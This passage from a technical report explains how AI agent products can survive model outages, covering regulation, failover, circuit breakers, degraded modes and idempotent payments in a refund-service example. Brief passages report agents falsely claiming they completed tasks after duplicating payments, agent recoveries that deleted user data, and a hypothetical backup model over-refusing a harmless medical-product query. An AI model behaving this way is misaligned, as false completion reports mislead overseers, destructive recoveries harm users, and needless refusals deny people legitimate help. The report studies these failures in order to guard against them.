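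The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). It binds banks, insurers, investment firms and many other EU financial firms, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have contingency measures that keep the business running and a documented, tested exit strategy. The strategy must allow for a decline in the service's quality as well as its failure, so it covers a model that still responds but has become worse. A rented model very probably counts as such a service, since a recital in Springlex's *Article 28 General principles* defines these services broadly as digital and data services that users receive on an ongoing basis. DORA does not specify which contingency measures to use, so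 either a second model or a team of people could satisfy it.

**The EU AI Act.** Articles 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk AI systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes for Article 15. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk fields. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles until 2 December 2027 for systems in fields like these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent-only product that replaces its model every year or so may soon lose the exemption.

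In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it in a particular case, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar. *Article 15* requires a system to be as resilient as possible to faults, and it allows but does not require makers to achieve this with redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to safely interrupt its operation. Both articles cover stopping a system safely but don't specify who serves the customer afterwards. In an agent-only product, a supervisor who decides not to use the agent for a case may have no other way to settle it.

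The **NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance for any organisation, and NIST is revising it. *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party AI systems or data, and it lists the ability to "fail safely" among the things an organisation should demonstrate before deployment. NIST's additional guidance for generative AI, in a copy on myctrl.tools, recommends documenting supply-chain risks to identify over-reliance on third parties. The framework sets no time limits and does not specify what a contingency process must contain.

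The refund service is probably outside all the binding rules, since it is not a financial firm and the AI Act does not list refunds for online purchases as a high-risk use. Its contracts could change that. If a bank hired the service to settle its customers' claims, the bank would remain fully responsible under the UK rules or DORA, and would have good reason to ask for the table of tolerances and responses before signing.

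## Switching automatically to another model or provider

The refund service plans to call in four people for its urgent cases, but software could first send those cases to another copy of the model, or to a different company's model, within about a minute of an outage. The software has to detect the failure, and it needs rules for when to retry, when to switch, and when to switch back. Standard methods for doing this long predate AI agents, but some of the usual settings suit agents badly.

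### Timeouts and retries

Sometimes a provider never answers a request or returns an error, so the product needs a timeout, a limit on how long it waits. The limit is hard to choose because language models' normal response times vary so much. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) measured response times while 100 conversations ran at once. Half the responses arrived within 4.5 seconds and three quarters within 6.7 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 17 seconds. A seven-second timeout would have cut off almost a quarter of the requests, and a 20-second timeout fewer than 1%. The answers in that test were short. An agent that writes long documents needs a longer limit, or one that restarts whenever more text arrives.

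After a timeout or an error, the product can send the request to the model again. This does no harm in itself, because the model only returns text. But repeating a tool call might pay a customer twice, so the product should automatically retry model requests but not payments.

The product should wait longer before each new attempt, and part of the wait should be random. Pandey and Singh used this rule:

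wait = the smaller of 30 seconds and 2^a + r seconds

Here *a* is the number of the attempt, counted from zero, and *r* is a random number between zero and one. The first wait is one to two seconds, the next two to three, then four to five, eight to nine and 16 to 17, so five retries add 31 to 36 seconds of waiting. The growing delay gives an overloaded provider time to recover. The random part, called jitter, keeps requests that failed together from all being retried at the same moment.

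The rule has a small flaw. From the sixth wait onward, 2^a is more than 30, so every client waits exactly 30 seconds and the jitter disappears. Adding the random part after applying the 30-second cap would fix this.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes what can happen when retries are not spaced out by growing random delays. A simulated provider returned an error to 100 agents working in parallel, and all of them retried after the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries used up the provider's rate limit, the number of requests it accepts in a given period. The original error was brief, but 25% of the requests failed permanently. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, a company that makes software for routing requests between providers. Their catalogue has only five failures, two from their own tests and three from public bug reports about a single product. It is good evidence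 that these failures happen, but it cannot show how common they are.

Pandey and Singh ran into the same problem with a real backup, the free version of Google's Gemini, which accepted 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations switched to it at once and retried every two seconds, the retries locked them out of the backup and crashed the routing software. Growing random delays between retries worked with the simulated provider, but they cannot raise a provider's limit. At 15 requests a minute, 100 waiting requests need almost seven minutes even if they queue perfectly. Because of the limit, Pandey and Singh left Gemini out of their final tests. The refund service sends 900 requests an hour (100 cases with nine responses each), or 15 a minute on average, so this backup would have had no spare capacity for a busy quarter of an hour.

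Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry a failed request. If the agent's code, the routing software and the provider's software library each try three times, one request can become 27. Only one layer should retry, and the others should pass the error on.

Retrying may work after a server error, but a request with a wrong password will fail every time. The code 429 normally means that a customer has exceeded its rate limit and should slow down, but a provider's fault can also cause it. On 2 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI wrongly rejected requests from its coding tool Codex with this code (OpenAI, 2026). Software that treated these errors as rate limiting would have slowed down and waited even though it had not reached its limit. If 429 errors continue for several minutes while traffic is normal, it makes sense to treat them as an outage.

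### The circuit breaker

Retries suit faults that last seconds. In an outage of hours they only delay every case by another half a minute, so the product also needs a circuit breaker. It has three states:

1. **Closed.** Requests go to the provider as usual, and the breaker counts the failures.
2. **Open.** After too many failures, the breaker stops calling the provider. Requests go straight to the backup or, if there is none, into a queue.
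3. **Half-open.** At intervals, the breaker lets one request through as a probe. If the probe succeeds, the breaker closes again.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* gives example thresholds for a circuit breaker. The breaker opens when 50% of requests fail within 60 seconds or when five in a row time out, and it sends a probe every 30 seconds. AWS recommends a separate breaker for each outside service, because a failed payment connection shouldn't trigger a change of model. It also recommends sharing the breaker's state among all agents so that each one doesn't have to detect the outage separately.

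The refund service sends a request about every four seconds. If the provider stops answering and the timeout is 20 seconds, the fifth timeout comes about 36 seconds after the outage begins. Over an average outage of 2.8 hours, the breaker would then send 336 probes instead of about 2,500 requests that would have failed.

Partial outages are harder for agents, because the breaker's 50% threshold counts failed requests and each case needs nine requests to succeed. Suppose 30% of requests fail at random and the product retries each failed request once. Both attempts fail 9% of the time, so the chance that all nine requests succeed is 0.91^9, or 43%. More than half of the cases fail while the breaker stays closed. Even with a second retry, about 22% of cases would fail. An agent product therefore needs a lower threshold or, better, a breaker that also counts failed cases.

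Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes similar settings for Agentforce. If at least 40% of its requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, Agentforce sends all traffic to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it returns after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. The long wait is meant to prevent switching back and forth during a partial recovery. If the breaker instead probed every 30 seconds and closed after one success, a service that still fails half its requests would pass the first probe half the time, and the breaker would close too early. Requiring several successful probes in a row would allow a return sooner than 20 minutes without much of this risk.

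### Parallel requests

A product can also send the same request to two models or providers and use whichever answer comes first. This protects against slow responses as well as failed ones, and the product doesn't have to decide when to switch. AWS points out that because the extra requests go out all the time, the load doesn't rise when something breaks. However, this approach doubles the model bill.

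Salesforce reduces the cost by sending the second request only if the first has not returned within a certain time. With the response times Pandey and Singh measured, waiting seven seconds before sending the second request would duplicate almost a quarter of requests. However, this adds load when the provider is already slow. An agent product must also act on only one of the two answers, because if both contain a request to issue a refund, running both would refund the customer twice.

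### The gateway

Many companies run these rules in a gateway, a layer of software between the product and the providers that routes requests, counts failures and translates each request into the format the chosen provider expects. LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter are well-known examples. With a gateway, the refund service's code can send every request the same way, whichever provider answers it.

The gateway is also a new hard dependency, because every request passes through it. Some of its faults appear only when a provider fails. Pandey and Singh analysed a bug in LiteLLM's counter of requests in progress. When a provider returned an error, the counter sometimes failed to go down. After enough errors it reached its maximum, and the gateway rejected every new request even though none was in progress. One user could clear the fault only by resetting the stored count by hand. The gateway could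 therefore keep rejecting requests after the provider had recovered.

### Why a rarely used backup can make an outage worse

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon, wrote the AWS article behind the company's advice against fallbacks. He argues that a fallback is hard to test because the conditions that trigger it, such as many machines overloading at once, are hard to reproduce. A bug in it can therefore go unnoticed for years, and by the time the bug matters, the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. A fallback is also usually worse than the main path in some way, since otherwise the company would use it all the time. Switching to it during a crisis also changes how the system behaves and where the load falls.

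Amazon learned this from an outage in about 2001. Its website had started to show up-to-date shipping speeds for every product, and the database that held them could not keep up with the requests. Engineers put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server and had the server fall back to querying the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the queries from every server locked up the database. The whole website went down because its servers were waiting for the database, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

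A model backup can fail in much the same way. If the refund service sends all its cases to one provider and keeps a second in reserve, the second goes from no traffic to 100 cases an hour within a minute when the first fails. Other companies that relied on the failed provider may be switching to the same backup at that moment. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) warns that automatic failover and uncontrolled retries can overload the surviving provider.

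Gabrielson first recommends making the main system more reliable and dropping the fallback. Amazon can do that because it owns its systems, but a company that rents a model cannot repair the provider's servers. He also recommends running the backup continuously, which turns it from a fallback into failover, and this is more useful for such a company.

For the refund service, this could mean sending 10 of every 100 cases to the second model on ordinary days. At 240 cases a day, the company would discover an expired password or a changed tool format within hours. It would also have a record of the second model's speed, cost and decisions. It would still have to arrange a high enough rate limit and occasionally send the second provider the full load, because the daily share doesn't show whether that provider can handle all 100 cases.

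The drawbacks are that two models need two sets of prompts and tests, and that a fault at either provider now affects some cases. Gabrielson relies mainly on Amazon's experience and one detailed example, so his argument supports a warning about untested code better than a general rule against fallbacks. AWS's own guidance for agents is less strict. It recommends chains of backup models, with regular tests and a notice to users when quality drops.

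### A second model is not a copy

When an ordinary web server fails, another server running the same program can replace it, and customers won't notice. Another company's model has had different training and may decide the same case differently. How much work a switch takes depends on the kind of backup:

| Backup | What carries over | What can still stop both |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model from the same provider | Most prompts and tool formats | An outage of the whole provider |
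| Same model on another cloud | Nearly everything | A fault in the model itself, or its retirement |
| Another provider's model | Little, until somebody has tested it | A shared cloud, network or gateway |

About 96% of the incidents in Microsoft's 2025 records affected a single endpoint, so switching to another model from the same provider would often be enough. It would not have helped on 3 September 2026, when several Claude models failed together.

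Instructions that one provider's model follows may be too vague for another's, and a model that is more cautious about medical topics might refuse to discuss a returned blood-pressure monitor. A long case that fits in the first model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once, may also be too long for the second. The gateway then has to shorten the conversation or return an error.

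Tool requests can break in translation without producing an immediate error. Pandey and Singh describe a case where a model asked for two tools at once and LiteLLM gave both requests the same number. The receiving program joined their inputs into one unusable piece of text and saved it in the conversation. The error appeared only at the next step and looked like a network problem.

Switching can also lose the conversation. Pandey and Singh tested this with 150 artificial conversations of seven to 11 messages. The user mentioned a fact in the first message, such as a preference for Thai food, and asked about it in the last. The test then cut off the first model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a gateway that forwarded the whole conversation, the second model gave 744 correct answers out of 750 over five runs, but with one that forwarded only the last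 message, it gave none. Most, and perhaps all, of the six other answers from the full-conversation runs left out a detail, such as the day of a date.

The comparison guaranteed the zero, because no model could have known the fact from the last message alone. Pandey and Singh describe this kind of gateway as standard practice, but they also say that LiteLLM resends the identical request, and an agent's request normally includes the whole conversation. The risk of losing context is greater for a product that lets the provider store the conversation, or whose gateway shortens it. Salesforce adjusts how many turns it passes to the new model, so some shortening happens in practice.

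An early version of the test software kept all conversations in one shared store. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100, the share of correct answers fell to about 28% because parts of one conversation overwrote parts of another and some turns disappeared. Every request still returned a success code. At the refund service, a fault like this could put one customer's order into another customer's claim while the reported error rate stayed at zero.

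These experiments measure memory, but a backup model could remember every detail of a claim and still refuse a refund it should pay. Tauschek advises companies to test the backup on their real prompts, tool calls and safety rules before they need it. The refund service could run both models on 300 past cases with payments disabled and have people review any disagreements. If the models disagree on 12 cases, or 4%, one person could review them in four hours. With a sample this size, the true rate of disagreement could be between about 2% and 7%. The test would also miss any case where both models make the same mistake.

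The result should influence how many cases the company switches. Suppose the main model decides one case in 100 wrongly and the backup three. Sending all 280 cases from an average outage to the backup would produce five or six extra wrong decisions. But most of those customers can wait, so the company could queue the ordinary cases and send only the 25 urgent ones, which would add one wrong decision every two outages. If the claim form identifies the urgent cases, the backup would receive nine an hour, slightly fewer than the ten it handles on an ordinary day, so the switch would not increase its load.

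### How much a second provider gains

Suppose each of two providers has a disruption 5% of the time, roughly the rate for Anthropic and OpenAI in Wu's registry. If the disruptions are independent, both providers are down 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or 22 hours a year. A single provider would be down for 438 hours.

The calculation fails if one event can stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Let *p* be the share of time that each provider is down and *β* the fraction of that time that comes from shared events. Then:

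both down = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared events, and the second covers the remaining disruptions that happen to overlap. With *p* = 5% and *β* = 10%, the result is 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%, or about 61 hours a year.

| Share of disruptions in common | Both providers down | Hours in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 22 |
| 5% | 0.48% | 42 |
| 10% | 0.70% | 61 |
| 20% | 1.16% | 102 |
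| 50% | 2.56% | 224 |

A second provider is still a large improvement in every row, but a third adds much less. If 10% of disruptions hit all three providers, the third reduces the total only from 61 hours to 45, because adding providers can't remove the 44 hours that they all share.

Shared events matter even more when the providers are reliable. The earlier estimate was that a provider is completely down 0.5% to 1% of the time. At 1% each, two independent providers would be down together for less than an hour a year. If they had 10% of their outages in common, they would be down together for 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times as long.

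The formula also assumes that the switch always works. A switch that fails in one outage out of ten adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year, and a gateway with 99.9% availability adds about nine more. The refund service would then be without a model for about 27 hours a year, compared with 88 hours on one provider. About 2,700 cases would arrive during those hours, instead of 8,760. More than half of the remaining downtime would come from the company's own switching equipment, which is another reason to use it every day.

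The 10% is an assumption. In Wu's registry, 27% of the disruptions with a stated cause came from a cloud service that the provider depended on. At the 5% rate, two providers using the same cloud would be down together for about 130 hours a year if every one of those faults hit both. That is probably too pessimistic, since many cloud faults affect only one region, and the 27% is also a rough figure. A company could get a better figure from the registry by counting the hours when both its providers were down and comparing them with the number expected by chance.

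The shared causes of outages are often invisible from outside. In June 2025, according to Tauschek, a faulty update at Google Cloud also disabled several services at Cloudflare, a separate company that many websites use to deliver their pages, because Cloudflare stored some data with an outside supplier that failed in the same incident. In October 2025, a fault at AWS disrupted both ChatGPT and Atlassian, whose software runs Anthropic's status page. On 23 July 2026, a failure during network maintenance at an infrastructure provider caused errors in ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. OpenAI (2026) reports that after a partial recovery, the provider's automatic protection against attacks caused a second wave of errors, and the incident lasted almost seven hours.

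### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages were common but that all three going down at once was unusual. The times below are in UTC and come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Tauschek.

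| Service | Began | Ended | API affected | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Yes | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | Yes | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, closed at 16:55 | Not listed | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | Reports from users, unconfirmed by Google | None |

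No common cause is known. Microsoft Azure, AWS and Cloudflare reported no large outage at the time that could explain all the failures. The triple overlap could be a coincidence. At the rates in Wu's registry, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok) would all have disruptions at the same time for about 23 minutes a year by chance alone. On 3 September, OpenAI fixed its problem 34 minutes after it began. Large outages at all three companies would overlap by chance for less than 23 minutes a year, since most disruptions in the registry are smaller.

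The Claude and Grok outages seem more likely to share a cause. They began within about seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners" for the outage in Memphis. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. In the registry, a disruption begins at Anthropic every 53 hours on average, so the chance that one begins within seven minutes of any given Grok disruption is about 0.4%. That figure is probably somewhat too low, because the time window was chosen after the event and the calculation ignores the busy hours when faults cluster. A shared cause still seems likely, but neither company has confirmed it.

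ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour later. Tauschek suggests that users and software switching away from a failed service may have strained the others. The timing would fit, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, which points to a separate fault.

Which providers a company combined mattered more than how many it used. A refund service that ran on Claude with Grok in reserve would have had no model for two hours and 46 minutes, and 277 cases would have been waiting, about 25 of them urgent. With OpenAI's API in reserve, it would probably have kept working, because OpenAI's incident record lists only ChatGPT and Codex. Before signing with a second provider, a company should ask both providers where their models run and which cloud, network and login services they use. It should ask again every few months, because providers rent new data centres and move their models between them.

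## Running a reduced service and protecting unfinished tasks

If the second provider is also down, or the company never had one, the refund service must run without its usual models. It can step down through degraded modes, each of which does less for customers but needs less to work. It must also protect the cases its agents had open when they stopped, because a careless restart could pay some refunds twice.

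### A sequence of degraded modes

AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests moving from a primary tool to a secondary one, then to a degraded mode, and finally to a person. It recommends storing this order in a central registry, so that the company can change it in one place instead of in every agent's code. Between the second provider and the person, the refund service could have four modes:

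| Mode | What customers still get | What the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or local model | Decisions on simple claims | Hardware, tested prompts and a limit on what the model may decide |
| Fixed rules | Payment of claims that meet written conditions | A claim form with separate fields, and a working fraud check |
| Read-only service | The status of existing claims | Web pages that read the database without an agent |
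| Queue with a notice | A receipt and an honest estimate of the wait | Storage, a prepared message and spare capacity for later |

These modes can run at the same time. A fixed rule can pay the simplest claims while the status page stays up and the remaining claims go into the queue.

A model on the company's own hardware keeps working when every provider is down. Suppose the company has one machine that handles requests one at a time, taking ten seconds for each. It can handle 360 requests an hour. At nine requests per case, that is 40 cases, enough for the nine urgent ones and 31 others. A smaller model will probably make more mistakes, so the company should cap the amount the model can pay out without review.

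Fixed rules need no model, but they can only choose between options that somebody has foreseen. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* gives an example from electricity networks, where agents plan how to reconnect customers after a power cut. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) uses a fixed rule if the model returns nothing, returns garbled output or picks an action that is not on the list of candidates. The rule gives each candidate plan a score and takes the highest:

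score = a × load restored + b × critical loads restored − c × voltage violations − d × overloaded lines

The operators set the weights *a* to *d* according to their priorities. A rule for refunds could be simpler and pay back one charge if the payment records show two identical charges for one order, the amount is under $100 and the fraud check passes. The rule can't be applied to a free-text complaint, so the form has to ask for the order number and the reason separately. If 30 of every 100 claims meet the conditions, the service can settle 30 an hour without a model. The service could also use the rule for these claims on ordinary days, which would keep the rule tested.

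In read-only mode, customers can look at their claims but nobody can change anything. This suits a failure where the company still trusts its existing records but doubts it can write correct ones.

The queue is the last mode, and its notice has to be accurate. "We are processing your claim" is false if no agent has opened the claim, so the notice should say that nobody has assessed it yet.

Each case record should state which mode handled the case. *AutoManifold* (2026), a system in which agents design charts of complex data, stores two fields with each result that record whether it used a fallback and why. If the refund service later finds a mistake in its fixed rule, the same two fields would let it pull out the affected claims in minutes.

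### Two systems that can run without their model

Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe agents that they installed on a solar telescope at Ganyu, in eastern China, in April 2026. The agents watch for clouds, solar flares and spoiled images, and a language model decides what to observe next. Because field stations can have unstable network connections, the system has four levels:

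| Level | What makes the decisions | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model | Under 5 seconds from instruction to action |
| 1 | A smaller model on site, using plain data summaries | Summaries in under 0.1 seconds, model not yet measured |
| 2 | The telescope's older rule-based scheduler | Under 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | Human observers | None given |

A monitoring program keeps calling the remote model. After three failures in a row, each with a five-second timeout, the system drops to level 1, and the change takes less than a minute. One successful call restores level 0.

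The local model at level 1 is the least certain part, since the station still lacks the graphics processors to test it properly. The scheduler at level 2 has the best record. It had already run the telescope for two and a half years, although it can only tell clear skies from cloudy ones and does not react to flares. Tong and colleagues' claim that the system can therefore never do worse than the old automation is slightly too strong, because their safety checks block dangerous commands but would let through a safe command to observe the wrong thing. Most of their tests replayed archived observations, and they report no results from a real outage.

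*Less Is More* describes a word game that reached its reduced mode by giving the model less to do. At first, a small model on the phone chose the secret word and wrote five hints. In early tests, 30–50% of its words had the wrong number of letters, and stricter instructions only reduced this to 10–15%. After five days of development, the words came from a prepared list and the model wrote only three hints. Template hints keep the game playable without the model, but they are dull, for example "It is something people know".

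One system could fall back on an old scheduler and the other on a word list, neither of which depended on a model. A company that started with agents has to write its rules and forms specifically for outages, and it may find, as the game's developer did, that some of the work never needed a model.

### When to return to full service

The telescope's system, like a circuit breaker that closes after one successful probe, may switch back and forth while the model is only partly working. If half of all probes fail at random, it takes an average of 14 probes to get the three failures in a row that trigger the reduced mode, and two to get the one success that ends it. The system would therefore drop to the reduced mode and return about once every 16 probes, which is seven or eight times an hour with a probe every 30 seconds.

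The telescope can probably tolerate this, because changing levels needs no restart and the next observation follows a different plan. At the refund service, each drop could interrupt about ten open cases, and customers would see the outage notice appear and disappear. Waiting for ten successful probes in a row would largely prevent this. If half the probes were failing, a run that long would take about 17 hours to occur by chance. After a real recovery, the wait would be five minutes, and about eight more cases would arrive in that time.

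The decision to switch to a reduced mode also needs more than one signal. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* recommends combining measurements from each stage of an agent's work, such as model responses and tool calls, into a single health state that automatically triggers a reduced mode. A company that measures only total response time will notice a slowdown but won't know which mode would help.

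### What a reduced mode costs on average

If a product works fully most of the time and in a reduced mode for a fraction *p* of the time, its expected performance is:

expected performance = (1 − p) × full + p × reduced

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, used this formula for a traffic-light controller that they tested in simulation. A language model reads messages such as "Ambulance approaching from North and going toward South" and marks which movements through the junction need priority. A separate program, which does not use the language model, then chooses the lights. If the model fails, this program carries on with no priorities marked. The simulation made the model fail at random in a set share of runs:

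| Runs without the model | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| 10% | 28.4 seconds | 76.8 seconds |
| 50% | 47.9 seconds | 76.2 seconds |
| 100% | 72.4 seconds | 74.9 seconds |

For emergency vehicles, the results match the formula: 0.9 × 23.5 + 0.1 × 72.4 = 28.4. Ordinary traffic moved slightly faster without the model, presumably because the lights no longer held other cars back for ambulances. A city that tracked only the average for all vehicles would have seen a small improvement and missed the failure.

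Without the model, the share of emergency vehicles that waited less than a minute fell from 99.2% to 84.7%. If the 84.7% figure and the average wait of 72.4 seconds describe the same vehicles, the slowest 15% must have waited at least 141 seconds on average.

The same thing happens at the refund service. Suppose an urgent case normally takes six minutes but takes 140 minutes during an outage, and the model is down 1% of the time. The expected time is 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 140 = 7.3 minutes, which is close to the normal time even though one customer in 100 waits more than two hours. The company should therefore report times for normal operation and outages separately.

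The traffic controller's model outputs only a list of 16 yes-or-no priorities, and Payra and colleagues point out that any other method of producing the list could replace the model. If the refund agents reduced each complaint to a similar short list (urgent or not, order number, reason, amount), a web form could supply the same list during an outage.

### One refund, interrupted

An agent can stop after it has changed something outside the company but before it has finished the job. Take a claim for $60, number 4821:

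1. The agent decides that a refund is due.
2. The company's code sends the payment request.
3. The payment company pays the customer.
4. The confirmation arrives, and the code records the payment.
5. The agent emails the customer and closes the case.

Suppose the company's server crashes between steps 3 and 4. The customer has the $60, but the company's database still lists the claim as unpaid. A new agent picks up the case, sees an unpaid claim and sends another $60.

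**Checkpoints** alone do not prevent this. If the code saves the agent's progress after every step, the new agent doesn't have to read the complaint again, but the last checkpoint dates from before the payment. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the agent's own state but cannot undo what the agent did to other systems (*ACRFence*, 2026). None of the 12 agent frameworks surveyed in that paper ensures that a tool's action takes effect exactly once.

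The code therefore has to save its intention as well. Before step 2, it records that it is about to pay $60 on claim 4821, together with an idempotency key, a unique label for this one payment. It sends the key with the request. If the payment company supports such keys and receives the same one again, it returns the first result and does not pay a second time. This turns the payment into an **idempotent action**. The table follows the case through each possible crash, using rules similar to those in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026):

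| When the crash happens | What the database contains | What the code does on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the intention | The last checkpoint | Continues from the checkpoint |
| After saving, before sending | An intention without a result | Asks the payment company, finds no payment, and sends the request with the same key |
| After the payment, before recording it | An intention without a result | Asks the payment company, finds the payment, and records it |
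| After recording, before the email | A recorded payment | Skips the payment and sends the email |

The database looks the same in the two middle rows, although the customer has the money in only one of them, so the code has to check with the other system. In fault-injection tests, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that blocking duplicates did not reveal what had happened to the original action. When the researchers removed the step that checks with the other system, uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain. Without that check, the refund service would have avoided a double payment but could not have told the customer whether the money was on its way.

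A payment tool that also records the payment removes much of the risk from model outages. If the agent has to record it with a second tool call, the model can fail between the two calls and leave the payment unrecorded. When the tool does both, only a crash or a lost connection can cause this.

**Compensating actions** correct mistakes that were not prevented. If a customer is paid $60 twice, the company can ask for $60 back or deduct it from a later refund. The method comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 database research, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies it to agents. It splits a long task, called a saga, into steps and pairs each step with an action that reverses it. If the task fails, the system runs the reversals, starting with the latest, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) does for agents. Preventing the second payment is still much better than trying to recover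 it, because a reversal can fail or cost money and the customer may already have spent the $60. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) adds that the duplicate still took place, even if it is later reversed.

### How well agents avoid duplicates by themselves

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested whether models check for an earlier action, such as a payment, before repeating it. The test covered 25,930 simulated tasks, with nine recent models and tools for billing, email, support tickets and similar jobs. Li made requests fail in different ways and counted how often an action took effect twice.

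When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was delayed and arrived after the check, the same models produced duplicates in 56% of cases. An agent that sees no payment cannot tell whether the request was lost or is still on its way, and Li proves that no amount of checking is enough without a known limit on the delay.

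Waiting helps only if the delay is short and predictable. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour before checking gave the right result in only 84% of cases. Offering an idempotency key on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the faults tested, with no extra waiting. In 90% of the tasks with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the job. The refund service therefore cannot rely on its agents' reports and should compare the payment company's list of payments with its own claims every day.

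Trofimov and Novikov's *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) studied failures that arose naturally in recorded runs of agents using simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. They confirmed 145 cases in which a block of the agent's code had failed after changing something. In about a quarter of such failures (24.6%, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 34%), the agent's recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. Idempotency keys would not have stopped the others, which deleted the user's data or took a new, wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the runs came from older or small models and nearly all the confirmed cases involved shopping, so the rate may not apply to a current refund agent.

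The two studies differ on whether a model can manage the keys. In a 17-case pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, a small model kept inventing new keys for the same action, and the keys did not measurably reduce harm. The models Li tested changed a key only twice in 490 retries after slow requests, although in another 56 retries the first attempt had no key. The better models are clearly more reliable, but there is no reason to have them manage the keys when ordinary code can.

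The code then needs a rule for making the key, and the obvious rules have gaps:

- **Run and step.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example "run-42/step-9", which every new attempt at that step must reuse. If the case restarts as run 43, the key changes and the protection is gone.
- **Content of the request.** Two identical requests get the same key. But a customer may be owed $60 twice, for two different orders, and the second refund would never go out. In the recorded runs, Trofimov and Novikov found that such keys would have caught every harmful action in about half of the harmful recoveries, but would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases.
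- **The debt itself.** *Mnemosyne* (2026) ties each payment to the obligation it settles and rejects a second payment for the same obligation even if the agent supplies a new key.

For refunds, the third rule works best. A key such as "order 7310, duplicate charge" stays the same if the case restarts, another agent takes over, or the customer resubmits the claim under a new number.

Duplicate requests can also arrive before an agent has done anything. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 a request started an agent run successfully, but a server in between returned an error to the sender, which repeated the request eight seconds later. The developers fixed this by storing each request for 30 seconds and answering any exact copy with the original response. A copy that arrives after a minute would still be treated as new,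 so the storage time has to be longer than the sender's longest retry delay. For the same reason, the team running the refund service should check how long its payment company stores a key.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions before an agent runs into those it can fully reverse, those it can partly reverse and those it cannot reverse, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. The refund service's list might look like this:

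| Action | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Marking a claim as approved | Yes, until the payment goes out |
| Cancelling a replacement order | Partly, if the item is still in stock |
| Paying a refund | Partly, if the customer returns the money |
| Sending an email | No, although a correction can follow |
| Sending one customer's details to another | No |
| Deleting evidence without a backup | No |

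An agent should leave such steps until every check has passed, and the service should not start them in a reduced mode unless delaying them would do more harm. The company can accept the nuisance of a duplicate email, but not the disclosure of private details.

Software for reversing agents' actions is still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Where reversal is impossible, for example because a customer has lost a deposit, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that the user is owed a decision. The case should go to somebody with the authority to offer or refuse compensation, rather than remain in an endless loop of failed reversals.

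### Clearing the backlog

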